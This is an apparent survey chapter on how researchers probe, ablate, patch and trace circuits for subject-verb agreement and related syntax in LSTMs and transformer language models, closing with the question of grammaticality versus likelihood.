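In *Under the Hood*, an early study of this question, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) examined the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on grammatical but meaningless sentences. They trained probes to predict from the LSTM's internal state at each word whether the verb should be singular or plural. In sentences where the LSTM later chose the wrong verb form, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before the attractor appeared.

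The researchers then tried to repair the state at that point:

1. Run the LSTM as far as the subject and pause it.
2. Use the probe to predict the verb's number from the LSTM's state.
3. Shift the state slightly, in the direction that brings the probe's prediction closer to the correct answer.
4. Let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence as usual.

The correction raised accuracy from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the LSTM originally gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". After the correction, "suggests" was clearly more probable, while the probabilities of the words between "estimate" and the verb hardly changed.

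The test set has only 41 ordinary sentences, so the first gain amounts to three sentences. The second gain is 18 sentences out of 369, which is better evidence. A small shift along a direction taken from the probe affected the verb several words later, so the LSTM must read number from something close to that direction. The experiment does not show how much the LSTM normally depends on that direction, because the researchers supplied the correct answer.

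### Erasing number from BERT

Removing information from a model's representations tests more directly whether the model uses it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general method that starts from an ordinary linear probe.

The probe's weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe only detects how far a hidden state h extends along it. Erasing subtracts that part of h:

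h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

This is a projection, which can also be written h′ = Ph, where P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖² and I is the identity matrix.

In the earlier example, the hidden state h is (2, −1) and the probe's weights w are (1.5, 0.5). Here w·h and ‖w‖² are both 2.5, so the formula subtracts w once and leaves (0.5, −1.5). The weighted sum is now 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0. The formula makes the weighted sum 0 for every other hidden state too, so the probe gives the same answer for every word.

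A new probe may still find number along another direction. The researchers therefore train a second probe on the edited hidden states, erase its direction too, and continue until a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common label. The complete edit is a chain of projections:

h′ = Pₖ … P₂P₁h

The model then carries on from h′ instead of h.

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri and colleagues applied this to BERT on the Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected. They hid the verb and erased number at one layer at a time, from either the subject noun or the hidden verb's position. The table gives the resulting loss in agreement accuracy, in percentage points.

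| Layer | Number erased at the noun | Number erased at the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any context) | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

A loss of around 30 points removes most of BERT's advantage over always choosing the singular, which is right for 68% of the full collection. Erasing the same number of random directions lowered accuracy by at most 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point at any other layer. BERT therefore uses grammatical number in the form that the probes found.

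The table also shows where BERT uses the number information. In the lower layers, the noun's hidden state supplies it. By layer 9, the information has reached the verb's position. A linear probe can still read number from the noun almost perfectly in layers 9 to 12, but erasing it there does not reduce agreement accuracy. So a probe can find number information at the noun even in layers where BERT no longer uses it.

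The model also turned out to encode number separately for nouns and verbs. Erasing the verb's directions from the noun did no harm, nor did the reverse. When Lasri and colleagues trained one probe on nouns and verbs together, it recovered number from both, but erasing the directions it found had little effect at the hidden verb. So even a probe with a perfect score can find a direction that the model doesn't use.

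To see how number information reaches the verb, the researchers blocked attention to the noun. Blocking it only from the verb's position lowered the score by about 10 points, even across many layers, while blocking it from every word lowered the score by up to about 40. Most of the information must therefore reach the verb through other words. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) found a similar movement from subject to verb in BERT. When a sentence contained another cue to the subject's number, such as a second verb that agreed with it, the information also spread to other words in the middle layers.

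### Moving a verb into the wrong clause

A model that followed the nearest-noun rule would also use grammatical number, so an experiment on syntax has to change the structure of the sentence without changing the number of any noun.

Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, did this with sentences like "The skater that the officers love is happy". The verb "is" stands outside the relative clause "that the officers love", so it agrees with "skater". If BERT wrongly represented the verb as part of the clause, it should be more likely to predict "are", to match "officers".

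They first trained probes to tell whether a word was inside a relative clause. The training sentences included pairs such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", so that the same words appeared both inside and outside a relative clause. All the verbs were in the past tense, to keep the probes from picking up agreement instead.

This gave eight directions, w₁ to w₈. Erasing them would have removed the information about the clause, but the researchers wanted to reverse it. They split each hidden state into the part along the eight directions and the rest, then rebuilt it in two versions:

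h(inside) = h(rest) + 4 × Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

h(outside) = h(rest) − 4 × Σ |wᵢ·h| wᵢ

Each wᵢ has length 1 and points towards "inside". The bars make every contribution positive, so all eight probes classify the first version as inside the clause and the second as outside it. The factor of 4 strengthens the edit, and the researchers found similar trends with other values.

Before the edit, the wrong verb form received about 8% of the probability that BERT base divided between "is" and "are". Putting the verb "inside" the clause at layer 7 raised that share by 14 points. Putting it "outside" lowered the share by 2 points at most, which is within the margin of error, but BERT had little room to improve. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong form, the "outside" edit lowered that form's share by up to 16 points.

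The edit had no significant effect where grammar predicts none. If both nouns are plural, as in "The officers that love the skaters are nice", the verb is plural whichever clause it belongs to, and BERT's preference stayed the same. It also stayed the same in sentences without a relative clause. Edits along random directions produced small changes that did not fit this pattern. If the edit had simply damaged the hidden states, it would probably have caused errors in all these sentences, so the results are good evidence that BERT uses the clause boundary to decide which noun the verb agrees with.

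Directions learned from one type of relative clause, such as "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed", also affected agreement after other types, though less strongly. BERT therefore seems to represent relative clauses partly as a general category.

Even after the strongest edit, however, BERT still gave most of the probability to the correct verb, so either it had other ways to find the subject or the edit missed some information about the clause. Only edits in layers 5 to 8 had the predicted effect, although probes detected relative clauses accurately in every layer.

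### What else an edit can damage

When a model does worse after an edit, the edit may have removed more than the researchers intended. The original amnesic probing experiments show how serious this problem can be. Elazar and colleagues erased six properties from BERT's last layer and measured how often it still predicted the right word overall, but they did not measure agreement separately.

Two results seemed to show the method at its best. Probes identified the first word of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information left word prediction at 94%. Erasing dependency labels, such as "subject" and "object", reduced it from 94% to 7%. Probes could find both properties, and only the labels seemed to matter at that layer. (The phrase boundaries may have done their work earlier, since erasing them from the middle layers did have a small effect when the word to be predicted was hidden.)

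But each round of erasing removes a direction for each of the 41 dependency labels, and the full procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in each hidden state. Removing 738 random directions reduced accuracy to 12%, so most of the drop in accuracy could have come from losing nearly all the other information in the hidden states.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties and added two gentler methods that each remove only a few directions. Mean projection removes one direction per label, which runs from the average hidden state of all other words to the average for words with that label. LEACE provably prevents any linear probe from recovering the property. Each cell in the table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after the researchers erased the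 property, followed by its accuracy when they instead erased the same number of random directions. Accuracy before any edit was 94.1%.

| Property | Repeated erasing: property / random | Mean projection: property / random | LEACE: property / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
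| Broad parts of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

With the original method, erasing dependency labels or detailed parts of speech did less harm than random erasing, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses either property. The gentler methods gave clear evidence that it uses all three properties, but the effect of erasing dependency labels shrank from 85 points to between 7 and 15. *LEACE* (2023) makes the same criticism of repeated erasing. In that paper's test, repeated erasing removed 360 dimensions and still left some part-of-speech information.

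Random erasing doesn't detect every kind of damage. Some properties are correlated, such as a word's grammatical role and its position in the sentence, so erasing one may partly erase the other. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased labels back to BERT and retrained the last step of its word prediction. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so erasing the dependency labels had also removed other information.

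The experiments on agreement are less open to this objection. Lasri and colleagues removed at most 70 directions, and Ravfogel and colleagues changed only eight. Both groups compared their results with those for random directions, and neither found an effect where a model that uses the information should show none.

An edit can also remove too little. These methods erase only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may rebuild the property from what is left. When Elazar and colleagues erased broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, an edit with no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one with an effect. The lack of effect for the noun in BERT's upper layers is more convincing, because the same procedure caused large losses in lower layers.

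### Output, readout and probe on the same sentences

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, returned to the comparison between probes and behaviour, this time with the same items and the same two-way choice for both. They studied who does what in sentences like these:

- John told Mary to leave.
- John promised Mary to leave.

In "John told Mary to leave", English speakers understand that Mary is to leave, and in "John promised Mary to leave", they understand that John is. "Leave" has no subject of its own in either sentence, and linguists call the noun that supplies the understood subject the controller. "Tell" is an object-control verb because its object is the controller, and "promise" is a subject-control verb. The two sentences differ only in the main verb, so a model that always picked the noun nearest to "leave" would be right about "told" and wrong about "promised".

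Lu and colleagues measured three things:

- **Output:** the model sees the sentence with a question, or with two paraphrases such as "John is understood to leave early" and "Mary is understood to leave early". The researchers compare the probabilities of the two answers.
- **Intermediate readout:** they take a hidden state from one of the layers and apply the model's own final step, which normally turns the last hidden state into word scores. They then compare the scores of the two nouns.
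- **Probe:** a linear classifier chooses between the two nouns on the basis of hidden states from the sentence.

In all seven models, the probe did at least as well as the readout, which did at least as well as the output. The table gives accuracy on all the items for four of the models.

| Model | Output | Best readout | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, base | 59.4% | 70.8% | 93.8% |
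| Llama-3.2-1B, base | 57.3% | 68.8% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-4 E4B, base | 56.2% | 60.4% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 79.2% | 79.2% | 100% |

The most striking gap was in the largest model, Qwen3-14B Instruct. On subject-control sentences, it chose the right paraphrase 58% of the time, while a probe recovered the controller in every item. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the answer but uses a shortcut, such as choosing the nearest noun, to produce its output.

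The benchmark has only 48 items, in English, Chinese and German. Of these, 24 test subject control, so a score of 58% means 14 correct answers. The readout and the probe also had an advantage over the output, because their scores come from whichever layer did best, and the probe could use several combinations of words as well. If 40 probes, one for each layer of Qwen3-14B, guessed independently on 24 items, the best of them would typically get about 70% right. Choosing the best result therefore explains part of the ordering in the table, but it cannot explain a score of 100%.

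A probe could also succeed by learning which verbs go with which answer. All eight German subject-control items use the same verb, "versprach" ("promised"). When the researchers tested the probe only on main verbs that were absent from its training set, its accuracy on subject control for Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 89%. That is still high, but the training set could include translations of the missing verb, which a multilingual model may represent similarly. In the six smaller models, the probes for subject control mostly failed this test, so their high scores are poor evidence that those models represent the controller.

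The low output score is also less solid than it looks. Lu and colleagues ran further versions of the task in which they averaged over both orders of the answer options. These are the results for Qwen3-14B Instruct:

| | Question | Paraphrase | Both orders of the options | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object control ("told") | 83% | 96% | 90% to 92% | 100% |
| Subject control ("promised") | 79% | 58% | 94% to 96% | 100% |

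When the order of the answer options was balanced, the model did slightly better on subject control than on object control, and most of the gap between output and probe disappeared. In the published example of the paraphrase task, the first noun in the sentence is also the first option. If all the items follow that order, a habit of choosing the second option would produce the same errors as a nearest-noun rule. The model was still right only half the time on subject control under one other scoring method, so its answers depend heavily on the format. The 58% is better evidence of trouble with a particular kind of question than of a failure to use syntax.

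Lu and colleagues also intervened on the hidden states of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct. They pushed the states along the direction that the probe had found, at strengths of up to five either way, and none of the 32 answers they examined changed. The model evidently did not use that direction to identify the controller, and the direction may have reflected particular verbs instead. Copying whole hidden states from one item to another did change some answers, both in this model and in Qwen3-14B Instruct. But whole states contain far more than the probe's direction, so this result does not show whether the larger model uses the information that its probe recovered so well.

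## Which parts of a model carry out agreement?

Erasing grammatical number from BERT's hidden states showed that BERT uses it, but not which parts of the model do so, because a hidden state is a running total to which many parts contribute. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads add information from other words, and a feed-forward network of several thousand neurons processes each word separately. Each neuron computes a single value, called its activation, from the hidden state. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the hidden state.

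To explain how a model carries out agreement, researchers have to find which heads and neurons detect the subject's number, which move it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and which raise the scores of the matching verb forms. They call such a group of parts a circuit.

### Switching parts off and swapping their activity

Ablation means switching a part off:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on an agreement test.
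2. Run the same sentences again, but hold the part's activity at zero, or at its average over many sentences.
3. Measure the accuracy again.
4. Repeat this with randomly chosen parts, because almost any damage lowers accuracy a little.

Replacing a part's activity with its average usually disrupts the model less than setting it to zero. If the activity is normally far from zero, a zero gives the later layers a value they never receive in ordinary use.

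Activation patching uses a minimal pair and replaces a part's activity instead of removing it:

1. Run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and save the activity of every part.
2. Run it on "The keys to the cabinet" without any changes.
3. Run the plural version again, but give one part the activity it had in the singular run.
4. Measure how far the model's preference moves from "are" towards "is".

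Let Δ be log P(is) − log P(are), which is positive when the model prefers "is". Then

recovery = (Δ patched − Δ plural) / (Δ singular − Δ plural).

Suppose Δ is 3 in the singular run, −2 in the plural run and 0.5 in the patched run. The recovery is (0.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.5. Patching this one part shifted Δ half as much as changing the noun did, and "is" is now about 1.6 times as probable as "are", although the subject is still plural. A recovery of 0 means patching the part made no difference, and a negative value means it shifted Δ further toward "are".

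Ablation tests whether a part is necessary for agreement, and patching tests whether changing the part's activity is enough to change the verb. The results can differ. If two heads carry the same information, removing just one may not disrupt agreement, even if patching that head can change the verb.

A patch can also succeed through a route that the model does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests for this by adding artificial pathways to four models, including GPT-2 small, and patching the models on agreement prompts. If a patch changes the verb only while an added pathway is switched on, it succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

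### Number units in an LSTM

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) gave the first detailed account of an agreement circuit in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They studied the English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had tested on nonsense sentences, setting each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time. Two units stood out because zeroing unit 776 hurt agreement only with plural subjects, and zeroing unit 988 hurt it only with singular ones.

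| Test sentences | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars greets … | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet … | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| The boys near the cars greet … | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9% | 75.3% | little change |

"Little change" means a loss of less than 10 points. With an attractor before the verb, removing the right unit reduced the LSTM's accuracy to chance.

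Each LSTM unit has an input gate, which controls how much new information it takes in, and a forget gate, which controls how much old information it keeps. The two number units stored the subject's number and kept it until the verb. A third unit, 1150, seemed to control when they did so. It became active at the subject and stayed active until the verb, even with two other nouns and two other verbs in between. Its exceptionally strong connections to the number units' gates acted to preserve the stored number and block new input. In "The boy near the cars", this would prevent "cars" from overwriting the number of "boy".

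The evidence for unit 1150 is mainly its timing and connections. Removing that unit alone had no exceptional effect on accuracy, unlike removing either number unit. But when Lakretz and colleagues removed a group of units that tracked the depth of the syntax tree, accuracy on most types of sentence with an intervening noun fell more than when they removed random groups.

The LSTM also had ten short-range units that tracked the number of the most recent noun. These mattered in easy sentences, where removing either long-range unit made little difference. Lakretz and colleagues found that when the LSTM chose the wrong verb, the long-range units nearly always still held the correct number. They suggest that interference from the short-range units caused the errors, which would be a mechanism for attraction.

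A store this small should have trouble holding two subjects at once. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* later found that an LSTM fell below chance on the inner verb of nested clauses, which would fit this prediction.

### Two patterns in transformers

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied a form of patching called causal mediation analysis to GPT-2, Transformer-XL and XLNet. They first measured the total effect of changing the subject's number. Suppose a model gives the correct verb form 40 times the probability of the incorrect one after a singular subject, and 50 times after a plural one. Changing the subject's number then changes the ratio between the two forms' probabilities by a factor of 40 × 50 = 2,000. The total effect is this factor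 minus 1, or 1,999.

In GPT-2, the average total effect was between 1,000 and 5,000 when the verb directly followed the subject. It was higher when an adverb came between them, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. Phrases containing another noun reduced the effect. Larger versions of GPT-2 did not consistently show larger effects.

The researchers then gave one neuron at a time the activation it would have had with the other subject, and looked at the most influential 5% of neurons in each layer. In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, these neurons' influence rose all the way to the top layers when the verb directly followed the subject. When anything separated the two, even a single adverb, their influence peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then dropped to zero.

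Finlayson and colleagues interpret these patterns as two mechanisms, one for adjacent subjects and verbs and one for separated ones, but the second could be the first with an extra step. When the subject is the last word before the verb, its number is already at the position where GPT-2 predicts the verb. If even one word separates them, attention has to move the number to that position.

XLNet showed the same pattern for all sentence types. Finlayson and colleagues suspect this is because XLNet learns to predict the words of a sentence in many different orders.

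Similar constructions shared more of their most influential neurons than dissimilar ones did. In larger versions of GPT-2, the strongest single neurons had less influence, and the effects extended over more layers. No transformer neuron in the study was as decisive as unit 776 was in the LSTM. The same method gave no consistent results for attention heads.

### Reversing the subject's number

Single neurons may have weak effects because number lies along a direction that combines many of them. Hao and Linzen, in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found such directions in BERT by the repeated probing that earlier researchers had used to erase information. They then went further and reversed the number:

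h′ = h − α Σ (bⱼ·h) bⱼ

Each bⱼ is a vector of length 1 whose direction carries grammatical number. Setting α = 1 in the formula erases number, α = 2 turns a singular into an equally strong plural, and higher values move it further toward plural. In the earlier two-dimensional example, erasing number meant subtracting the probe's weights (1.5, 0.5) once from (2, −1). Subtracting them twice gives (−1, −2), which changes the weighted sum from 2.5 to −2.5.

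The test sentences had a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The author that the teachers admire is happy". The strongest edit used eight directions and α = 5. Before the edit, BERT chose the correct verb 91.7% of the time. After an edit to every word's hidden state at layer 8, it chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time. After an edit at the verb's position in the last layer, it chose the correct verb 7.6% of the time. Results were similar in 25 other copies of BERT, each trained from a different random start.

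This strong edit pushed accuracy close to zero, whereas simply damaging the hidden states would push it towards 50%. When Hao and Linzen applied the edit to words other than nouns and verbs, BERT predicted those words as well as before. Using eight random directions instead made its predictions of those words far worse.

Hao and Linzen conclude that this encoding determines the verb form, and contrast their result with the effects of at most 35 points that Ravfogel and colleagues found. The comparison is not quite fair, because Ravfogel and colleagues changed whether the verb seemed to be inside a relative clause, not the number of the subject. Together, the two studies suggest that researchers can almost completely control the number BERT uses for the verb, but can only partly control which noun supplies it.

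### From features to a small circuit

A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of important neurons explains little. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders to get around this problem. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features respond to something people can recognise, such as plural nouns.

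They looked for agreement circuits in Pythia-70M, a very small model with 70 million parameters, and measured each circuit's faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's preference between the two verb forms. The value m(circuit) is that preference when everything outside the circuit is held at its average activity, and m(nothing) is the preference when the whole model is held at its average activity. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's full preference.

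Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the preference, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Part of this advantage is artificial, because the feature circuits also include error terms, which contain everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since shown that neuron circuits can be just as small.

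Marks and colleagues examined one circuit in detail, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like does". It had two pathways, both starting with features that detect the grammatical number of "athlete". In one, these features directly made matching verbs more likely. In the other, features that detect the boundary of a relative clause or prepositional phrase helped move this information to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. The circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars have" was much the same.

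This looks like the beginning of an explanation of how a model skips over "managers". The researchers included only the 86 most influential nodes to keep the circuit small enough to inspect, and about four-fifths of the model's preference came from parts they left out (the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21).

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) reached much higher figures with a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B, which has more than 130,000 neurons and 128 heads. They ranked the neurons with relevance patching, a fast method, introduced in *RelP* (2025), for estimating a part's effect. They then added a few neurons by hand and tested the whole circuit directly.

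Ten of the neurons act at the subject, where they respond strongly to plural nouns. The attention head, head 7 in layer 13, carries the subject's number to the last word before the verb, and almost all of its effect on agreement lies along a single direction. The other eight neurons act at that last word, where most of them support the correct verb form and some work against it.

In sentences like "The key to the cabinet is", the correct verb form was typically about 32 times as probable as the incorrect one. Ablating the circuit by holding its activity at its average reduced this ratio to about two. Patching in the circuit's activity from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number made the incorrect form about ten times as probable as the correct one. On a logarithmic scale, the ablation removed 78% of the preference for the correct form, and the patch achieved 83% of the effect of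 changing the noun.

| Type of sentence | Preference lost by ablation | Effect of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase ("The key to the cabinet is") | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Real sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

Yao and colleagues chose the circuit using only sentences with prepositional phrases, so its success on the other types is good evidence that the model uses one mechanism for several constructions. However, the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb. They also describe it as incomplete, because a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number. They made many decisions by hand and do not yet have a general procedure for finding equally small circuits in other models.

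### Do other kinds of agreement use the same parts?

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied other syntactic rules as well as subject-verb agreement. They looked for the units involved in each of the 67 BLiMP paradigms in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. A unit is one number in the hidden state at one layer. For each paradigm, they took half of the sentence pairs and selected the 1% of units (870 in Gemma 3 4B) whose activity differed most consistently between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Then they set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half of the pairs.

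Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 points for random units, but the loss varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, while DeepSeek lost only 0.76 and the other four lost between 3.9 and 5.5. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average loss would have been 3.9 points.

The gap between selected and random units also depended on the type of ablation:

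| Ablation | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 1% of units, set to an average value | 7.88 points | 5.82 points |
| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |

In the last two rows, most of the damage would have occurred whichever units the researchers had chosen. The selected units contribute to grammatical performance, but the evidence that they contribute more than other units is weaker than the main result suggests.

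The study mainly tested whether different rules share units. Pairs of subject-verb agreement paradigms shared 40% of their units on average, compared with about 1% for two sets chosen at random. Subject-verb paradigms shared 23% with paradigms for other kinds of agreement, such as "these casseroles" and "herself", but only 7% with the rest of BLiMP. No unit was selected for all 67 paradigms, so the models do not seem to have a general-purpose syntax component of this kind.

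Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement forms a real category inside the models, but one of their controls makes this less clear. They replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar, and selected the units that responded. These units had a 13% overlap with the agreement units, more than the agreement units had with the units for other syntactic rules. Some of the overlap between types of agreement may therefore come from a general sensitivity to noun and verb forms. The researchers also did not test whether removing only the units shared between types of agreement harms every type.

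### How much do languages share?

Kryvosheieva and colleagues extended the comparison to number agreement in other languages, using Gemma and the sentence pairs from MultiBLiMP. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72% of their selected units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Across 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units (a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). This correlation is moderate and comes from a single model. Languages with similar syntax are also often related and have similar words, which could increase the overlap without any shared grammar.

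Shared units do not have to do the same job in both languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, tested this directly for English and Spanish in Google's Gemma 2B. In both languages, patching identified the same attention head as the most important. It wrote the subject's number along one direction, and a small set of neurons in later steps read it. One of these neurons favoured "are" and "were" when its activation was positive, and "is", "has" and "was" when it was negative. (The head happens to be number 7 in layer 13, as in Pythia-1B, but head numbers have no common meaning across models.)

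The researchers then added the number direction they found in English to the head's output in Spanish sentences with singular subjects, and Gemma switched to plural Spanish verbs. Subtracting it from sentences with plural subjects produced singular verbs, and the model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same. This is stronger evidence that the two languages share a mechanism for agreement than any overlap in units, because a direction found in English changed the number of Spanish verbs.

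Ferrando and Costa-jussà found a similar head in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, although in Gemma 2 2B the English direction fully reversed only the plural verbs. They caution that the result may not extend to other model families or to less closely related languages.

Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied 29 languages and six models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They patched every attention head and calculated its recovery to map the important heads for each language. Then they correlated the maps of different languages within the same model. The average correlation was 0.59 among the 24 languages they classed as having overt agreement, meaning that the verb's form shows its subject's person or number. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which two verb forms they compared.

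Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish verbs do not change with the subject, so there are no two forms to compare. For these languages, the researchers measured how much each patch raised the score of the expected verb. The resulting maps were less similar to the maps for the 24 languages than those 24 maps were to one another.

English falls in between, because most of its verbs change only in the third person singular, as in "he speaks". In all six models, the English map was more similar to the maps of the 24 languages when the comparison involved that form than when it involved, for example, "I speak" and "you speak". Both comparisons use English, so the difference supports the view that the models use the shared heads when a verb must mark agreement. Instruction tuning had no consistent effect on these similarities.

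The prompts in this study had the form "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language, so they were unlike ordinary sentences. Gidi and colleagues kept only items that the model answered correctly, so the maps describe successful conjugation and not the sources of errors. The most important limitation is that the subject was always a pronoun, with no other noun to confuse it with and at most the first part of the verb between it and the ending that the model had to predict. The results show that languages share machinery for turning a known subject into a verb form, but the study did not test how a model finds the subject.

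### Finding the right noun

The best evidence concerns how information about number reaches the verb. In Pythia-1B and Gemma 2B, researchers have identified the attention head that carries this information and some of the neurons that respond to it, and they can switch the verb between singular and plural by changing a single direction in the model's activations. They have not identified with the same precision how the models select "keys" rather than "cabinet" as the source of the number in a phrase like "the keys to the cabinet".

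Most patching experiments are limited in what they can show about this step because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the number of the subject, and the researchers already know where the subject is. Patching can trace the signal from "keys" to "are", but it does not explain why "cabinet" has so little influence.

The delivering head in Gemma 2B does not fully explain the choice either. It attends broadly to the words before the verb, not mainly to the subject. In sentences like "The executive that embarrassed the manager has", patching showed that "that" and "embarrassed" already carry the number of "executive" in the middle layers. The model has probably at least partly identified the subject before this head becomes active.

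Some attention heads link verbs to their subjects. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) studies four of them in GPT-2 small, with sentences such as "The flower by the bed is blooming", where the last word suggests which noun the model has treated as the subject. But these heads attend from the verb back to the subject, which is possible in a next-word model only once the verb is in the text. By then, "is" or "are" has already been chosen.

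To study how a model chooses the noun that a verb agrees with, an experiment has to change a sentence's structure while keeping its nouns the same. Ravfogel and colleagues came close when they made BERT treat a verb as part of a relative clause, which made the wrong verb form more probable. The LSTM's unit 1150 and the boundary features in Pythia-70M suggest how a model might keep track of such structure. However, the evidence for unit 1150 is largely indirect, and the circuit with the boundary features explains only about a fifth of the model's preference. In Pythia-1B, the errors left at the end of training occur in sentences where another noun differs in number from the subject, and the 18-neuron circuit does not explain why the model fails on those sentences but succeeds on similar ones.

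## Can a model tell an ungrammatical sentence from an unlikely one?

"The key to the cabinets are on the table" breaks the agreement rule, but people produce sentences like it fairly often. A sentence that begins "The key to the cabinets was so thoroughly rusted" and goes on to say that the key no longer fits the keyhole is grammatical, but hardly anyone will ever have a reason to write it. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use this contrast in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* to separate grammaticality from likelihood. A language model learns only to make its training text probable, and that text includes people's mistakes, so the model might have learned what people tend to write without learning which of it is grammatical.

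The objection dates to 1957, when Chomsky compared the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with its reversal, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither was likely to have occurred in English before, so he argued that a statistical model would reject both for the same reason. But according to Sprouse and colleagues, speakers remember the first easily after one or two hearings, while they recite the second like a list and struggle to remember it.

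Chomsky's own example turned out to be a poor one because, as Sprouse and colleagues point out, counts of three-word sequences already make the reversed version about 38 times less probable. Futrell (2026) presents a new pair of this kind in lecture slides, giving GPT-2's probabilities as about 2⁻⁹⁰ for "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" and 2⁻⁹³ for the same words in reverse. The grammatical order is about eight times as probable, but this difference is small enough that replacing one ordinary word with a much rarer one could easily cancel it out.

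In 2023, the linguist Roni Katzir restated the objection for modern models, arguing that the distinction between grammaticality and likelihood is "entirely foreign" to them. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, note that Katzir supported this with questions that a model answered by preferring a likely but ungrammatical continuation over a grammatical one.

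### When probability is evidence about grammar

The best reply is that minimal pairs never set a common mistake against a strange but correct sentence, because both versions have the same meaning and nearly all the same words. Jennifer Hu and colleagues worked out in 2025 and 2026 why this matters, using a simple account of where text comes from. A writer has a message to convey and then puts it into words, usually correctly but sometimes with a slip. The probability of a sentence s is then

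P(s) = Σ P(message) × P(s | message),

where the sum runs over every message that s could express. The table applies this to the sentences about the key, with invented numbers and one message per sentence.

| Sentence | Message | Wording, given the message | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets is on the table | 10⁻⁶ | 0.09 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| The key to the cabinets are on the table | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
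| The sentence about the rusted key | 10⁻¹² | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |

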